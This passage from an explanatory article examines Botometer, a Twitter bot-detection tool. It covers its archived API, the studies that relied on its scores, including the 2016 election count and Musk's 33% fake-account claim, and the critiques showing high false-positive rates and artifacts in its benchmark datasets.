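Ferrara remained involved from USC, but the project stayed based in Indiana. He was the second of five authors on the version 2 paper, the fourth of six on the version 3 paper, and the second of three on the 2022 tutorial. He did not co-write the version 4 or BotometerLite papers, according to the references in the Observatory on Social Media's *Botometer X Python API* (2024). Varol, Yang and Menczer co-wrote both.

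Judging by the author lists, Ferrara seems to have had little to do with the two redesigns of 2020, though such lists are a rough guide to who did what, and he may well have given advice that they don't record. His later contributions seem to have been helping to update and explain the tool in version 3, and teaching other researchers how to use it.

### The end of live scoring

Botometer needed data from Twitter for every new score. After Elon Musk bought the company, it ended the free data access that researchers had relied on. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023), the Observatory lost access to Twitter data in mid-2023. It had signed two open letters against the change, and afterwards it had to revise a project meant to improve its public tools. By then Botometer had answered more than half a billion queries.

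Only an archive, Botometer X, remained. In June 2024 the team released an API for it. Users send a list of account names or ID numbers and receive scores that the team had already calculated from data gathered before June 2023, along with the date of each calculation. They no longer need a Twitter developer account. In an example from the Observatory on Social Media's instructions, Botometer's own Twitter account has a score of 0.09, dated 27 May 2023.

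The archived scores come from BotometerLite, so they reflect an account's profile, not its tweets. They are useful mainly to people studying Twitter's past. An account may have changed owners or behaviour since 2023, and scores changed even when the service was live. Yang and colleagues followed one account that posted about 16 times a week and found that its version 4 score rose and fell between September 2020 and November 2021.

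As of late 2026, Botometer's live checker is gone, but *Botometer Pro Api*, an entry in Indiana University's data catalogue, still lists the API as publicly available. According to the catalogue, users can retrieve archived scores or calculate new ones from data they supply. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Botometer* (2022), a directory entry last updated in July 2026, marks the project as "put to rest" and links to an old web address. The two entries are compatible if the directory means the live checker.

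There may also be a successor. On 28 October 2026 the Observatory on Social Media announced updates to its public tools in *New OSoMe tools*, and the main picture's file name is "BotometerBlueScreenshot". This could refer to a version for Bluesky, a rival network for which the Observatory was already building data collection in 2023. The file name is weak evidence, though, and doesn't establish what the tool does or whether it shares more than a name with the Twitter classifier.

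## What did people conclude from the scores, and were they right to?

Researchers mostly used Botometer either to count the bots in a debate or to remove bots before studying people. By 2022 it handled about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to the tutorial by Yang and colleagues. For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser searched Google Scholar for the tool's two names in July 2020 and got 918 results, almost half of them from 2019 or later. Some of those papers only mention the tool, and a few criticise it, but a lot of published work clearly relied on its scores.

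### The 2016 election study

Ferrara and Alessandro Bessi produced one of the early counts in November 2016. They collected 20.7 million tweets about the US presidential election, posted by about 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October. Twitter's limits prevented them from scoring every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active and counted any that scored above 0.5 as a bot.

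That gave 7,183 bots, which had posted 2.3 million tweets. Another 40,163 accounts counted as human, and the rest were undecided, suspended or deleted. Bessi and Ferrara then assumed that the other 2.7 million accounts had the same mix. This produced their headline figures of about 400,000 bots (15% of the accounts) and 3.8 million bot tweets (19% of the conversation).

The extrapolation is hard to defend. The 50,000 accounts averaged about 250 tweets each, while the rest averaged about three. Bessi and Ferrara listed constant posting among the strongest signs of a bot, so there was little reason to expect as high a share of bots among accounts that had tweeted about three times. The accounts the tool flagged wrote about 11% of the tweets, and the remaining 8 percentage points came from the extrapolation.

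They also argued that a higher threshold would have changed little, because most scores lay between 0.2 and 0.5. But a lower one would have added many more bots, and other researchers did use lower thresholds. In *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), Pew Research Center estimated that automated accounts had posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Pew chose a threshold of about 0.43 after comparing the scores with two sets of accounts that people had labelled. The sets were small, with 100 and 206 accounts, but they at least gave Pew a reason for its choice.

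Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral used the tool to filter suspected bots out of their data. In a 2018 article in *Science*, they concluded that humans, not bots, made false news spread faster than true news on Twitter. Filtering is less risky than counting bots, since a researcher can repeat the analysis with the suspected bots left in and see whether the result changes.

### Elon Musk's 33%

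In July 2022 Elon Musk tried to back out of his $44 billion agreement to buy Twitter, saying the company had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to. Musk's experts used Botometer to check accounts that had been publicly active in the first week of July, and estimated that 33% of them were false or spam. Both sides' arguments appear in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), which reproduces Twitter's court filing of 4 August.

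Only about 30% of Twitter's daily users publicly tweeted or liked anything, and 33% of these active accounts were flagged. Musk's side assumed that all the silent accounts were genuine, calculated that 10% of the total were fake, and called this a conservative minimum. The assumption about silent accounts was conservative, but the estimate also assumed that every flagged account was fake.

Twitter replied that Musk's team had never said what score it counted as spam, so nobody could check the figure. This was a strong objection, because a different threshold would have given a different percentage. Twitter also pointed out that it allowed many bots, such as those that report earthquakes, so a tool that detects automation doesn't measure spam. It added that Botometer had given Musk's own account 4 out of 5. One mistake about a very unusual account is weak evidence about how the tool scored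 the others.

Botometer's makers agreed with Twitter on this point. Yang told the BBC that the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything", as reported in The Independent's *Elon Musk is detecting Twitter bots with a tool*. In another interview, quoted in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, he advised against setting an arbitrary threshold and calling every account above it a bot. Ferrara's election study had used much the same method six years earlier, though it stated its threshold.

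### Politicians and declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on easy cases. Their 4,134 accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, who are certainly human, and 955 bots, most of them self-declared. The rest came from the set that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. From March to June 2019, a script requested a score for each account every night from version 3 of the tool.

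Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used the score that ignores language and found an AUC (the chance that a random bot outscores a random human) of 0.93 for the American politicians and the declared bots. For German politicians and German bots, it was 0.76. There were only 27 German bots, but replacing them with the much larger English-language set raised the AUC only to 0.77. The lower AUC was therefore at least partly due to the German politicians' scores.

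They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which a well-known German study had used. For every 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, their results work out roughly as follows:

| Accounts tested | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 30 | 21 | 120 |
| German politicians and declared bots | 15 | 48 | 135 |

In the second case, about three-quarters of the accounts flagged as bots belonged to members of parliament. Yet a researcher who counted flagged accounts would still have underestimated the share of bots, reporting about 6% when the true figure was 15%.

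The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected declared bots were above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same was true of 7% of the German politicians but under 1% of the Americans. Anyone who scored the accounts only once would have got a somewhat different list of bots on a different day.

Botometer's makers reasonably suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found one who automatically copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive, and the makers acknowledge that Botometer handles inactive accounts poorly. Automation therefore doesn't explain most of these high scores, although Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that version 4, released as they were finishing, performed better overall.

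### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Florian Gallwitz, of the Nuremberg Institute of Technology, and the data journalist Michael Kreil argued in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that studies using Botometer to detect social bots had really measured false positives.

Their theoretical argument is that a classifier needs some assumption about how common bots are, because an account with a given score is more likely to be a bot where bots are common. Choosing a threshold amounts to choosing this assumption, so using the threshold to estimate how common bots are is circular.

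The circle can be broken if the error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

With the 2017 false positive rate of 15% and false negative rate of 11%, a sample in which the tool flagged 20% of accounts would contain about 7% bots. But this calculation works only if the error rates apply to the accounts being scored. In the election study, the tool flagged 14.4% of the accounts it scored, which would put the share of bots slightly below zero. The 2017 test used deliberately difficult accounts, so its false positive rate was probably too high for the election sample. Nobody knew the right rate, so the 14.4% could mean many bots or hardly any.

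The rest of the case consists of two hand checks. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had reported that the share of bots among followers of German political parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil tried to repeat this in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, 51.8% of the followers were classified as bots. They closely examined every 2,500th account on the sorted list, 109 in all, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted exactly once, which was enough to produce a very high score.

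For the second check, Gallwitz and Kreil used a study by Adam Dunn and colleagues of tweets about vaccines. Dunn's team shared its list of 197,971 accounts with scores above 0.5, and Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of them, 11 of which no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatric nurse in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, but none spread criticism of vaccines.

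Yang and colleagues, including Ferrara, replied in their tutorial, where they complained that critics picked small groups of accounts with high error rates in order to dismiss the whole field. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave a longer reply. Menczer was also a co-author of that paper, but Ferrara was not.

The charge of cherry-picking is fair for some of the evidence. Gallwitz and Kreil also reported that Botometer misclassified as bots 12% of Nobel laureates and, in April 2018, 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter. Laureates and politicians are unlike ordinary users, and Cresci and colleagues note that teams with special software often run their accounts. By May 2019 the figure for Congress had fallen to 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that Botometer's makers had added these politicians to the training data. Version 3,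 which was launched between those dates and used thousands of celebrities as examples of humans, might also explain the drop.

But the charge doesn't apply to the two hand checks, which sampled accounts at fixed intervals from the full lists. Cresci and colleagues object that 109 accounts were only 0.04% of those flagged, but this is a mistake, because a sample's reliability depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. (Twitter made the same point when Musk attacked its sampling.) If even 5% of the flagged accounts had been bots, the chance of finding none among 109 would have been about 0.4%.

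They have a stronger case about the German replication. Gallwitz and Kreil used a later version of Botometer on a different set of followers, after Twitter had had 20 months to suspend bots. Their check shows that the 2019 scores were useless for this purpose, but it can't show that Keller and Klinger's 9.9% was all false positives. Gallwitz and Kreil still wrote that the best guess for the number of social bots was zero, which goes well beyond their evidence.

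Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for accounts that pretend to be human to manipulate opinion, while Botometer is meant to detect automation, good or bad. Cresci and colleagues object that the hand checks counted people who posted through other apps as human and ignored suspended accounts. Both objections are legitimate, but neither changes the results much. In the vaccine sample, even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, 116 of the 132 accounts (88%) would still have been false positives.

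Two other teams got similar results when they checked their own data. One labelled 500 random accounts from a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. Another examined 68 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine opinions and found that only one was automated. Neither team had set out to discredit the tool, which makes their results harder to dismiss.

Some conclusions in the original studies may still hold. Dunn and colleagues, for example, concluded that bots played only a limited part in spreading criticism of vaccines. If most of the accounts they classified as bots belonged to people, bots played an even smaller part than they thought.

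### Datasets that one question could sort

Botometer did badly in these checks, yet it reached an AUC of 0.99 in its makers' tests. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They took the standard collections of labelled accounts, several of which had been used to train Botometer, and trained decision trees that classified each account using at most four questions in a row. On most collections, the trees came within five percentage points of the accuracy of the best published model.

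On one popular collection, a single question, such as whether the account had used the word "earthquake", was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts there came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so they had all tweeted the word. On the Texas A&M decoy data, a decision tree two questions deep reached 91%, with the account's creation date as an important clue.

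This is more likely because the classifiers had learned how each collection was put together than because bots are easy to spot. If bots were easy to spot, a classifier trained on some collections should work on the others. Hays and colleagues checked this by training random forests on all the collections but one and testing them on the one left out. In six cases out of ten, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly) was between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of the better results involved collections that overlapped or came from the same research group.

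Hays and colleagues did not test Botometer itself. Their random forests used at most four numbers per account, such as follower and tweet counts, while Botometer used more than a thousand. Their result casts doubt on the 0.99 but does not show what the figure should have been.

Cresci and colleagues reply that it is unfair to compare a decision tree built for one collection with a general-purpose detector. They add that peculiar collections are unavoidable because the same operator often runs many bots, which then resemble one another. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the earthquakes, which were a peculiarity of the human accounts. They also say, correctly, that earlier research had already found that such classifiers generalise poorly. This is a complaint about who deserves credit for the finding. In making it, they accept the finding itself, which is what matters to anyone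 who relied on the 0.99 score.

### What the makers recommended instead

In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label some accounts from their own data by hand and choose a threshold that works on those. Where this is impractical, researchers should try several thresholds. Better still, they should compare the whole distribution of scores between groups. The tutorial also advises them never to use a score to call an opponent a bot.

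An example in the tutorial shows why. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets for each of three cashtags, $SHIB and $FLOKI (both cryptocurrencies) and $AAPL (Apple), and asked which had the most tweets from likely bots.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | $SHIB highest, then $FLOKI, then $AAPL |
| Threshold of 0.7 | $AAPL highest, the other two about equal |
| Whole distribution | $SHIB and $FLOKI about equal, both above $AAPL |

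Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, so those accounts counted as bots at the first threshold but not the second. Apple had more scores close to 1. All the differences in the table were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one threshold could have confidently published either ranking, depending on the threshold.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the cryptocurrencies attracted more automated activity overall, but that Apple attracted more highly automated accounts. Their conclusion is plausible, but nobody labelled the accounts by hand, and a higher score means that an account more closely resembles known bots, which isn't quite the same as being more automated.

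Comparing score distributions avoids an arbitrary threshold, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups with the same share of bots could have differently shaped distributions, and advised against the method. For instance, German and American politicians are all human but still get different scores. The comparison is probably reasonable for similar groups, such as English-speaking accounts discussing two cryptocurrencies, and unreliable across languages or between active and inactive users.

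The only advice both sides share is to label accounts by hand, which addresses most of the criticism. But it also removes much of the appeal of the tool, which let a researcher score a million accounts without looking at them.

### Accounts that post text from language models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in 2023 Ferrara published a paper on what it meant for bot detection. Botometer's developers had little time to adapt the tool, because it lost its live Twitter data in mid-2023. Botometer's training data came from a period when bots mostly retweeted, repeated themselves or filled in templates.

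Language models probably weaken the content and sentiment features more than the timing and network features, because a model can vary an account's wording endlessly without changing when it posts or which accounts it is connected to. An operator who runs a hundred fluent accounts on one schedule still leaves a pattern, though it may be visible only when the accounts are examined together.

In the March 2025 revision of their article, Cresci and colleagues describe bot detection as increasingly challenging and say that classifiers trained on labelled examples, as Botometer was, have known trouble with unfamiliar accounts. They describe searching for groups of accounts that behave alike as a possible solution. This approach also depends less on labels, which are harder to get when bots write fluently. Botometer's labellers often disagreed even when b
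ots' writing was easier to recognise.
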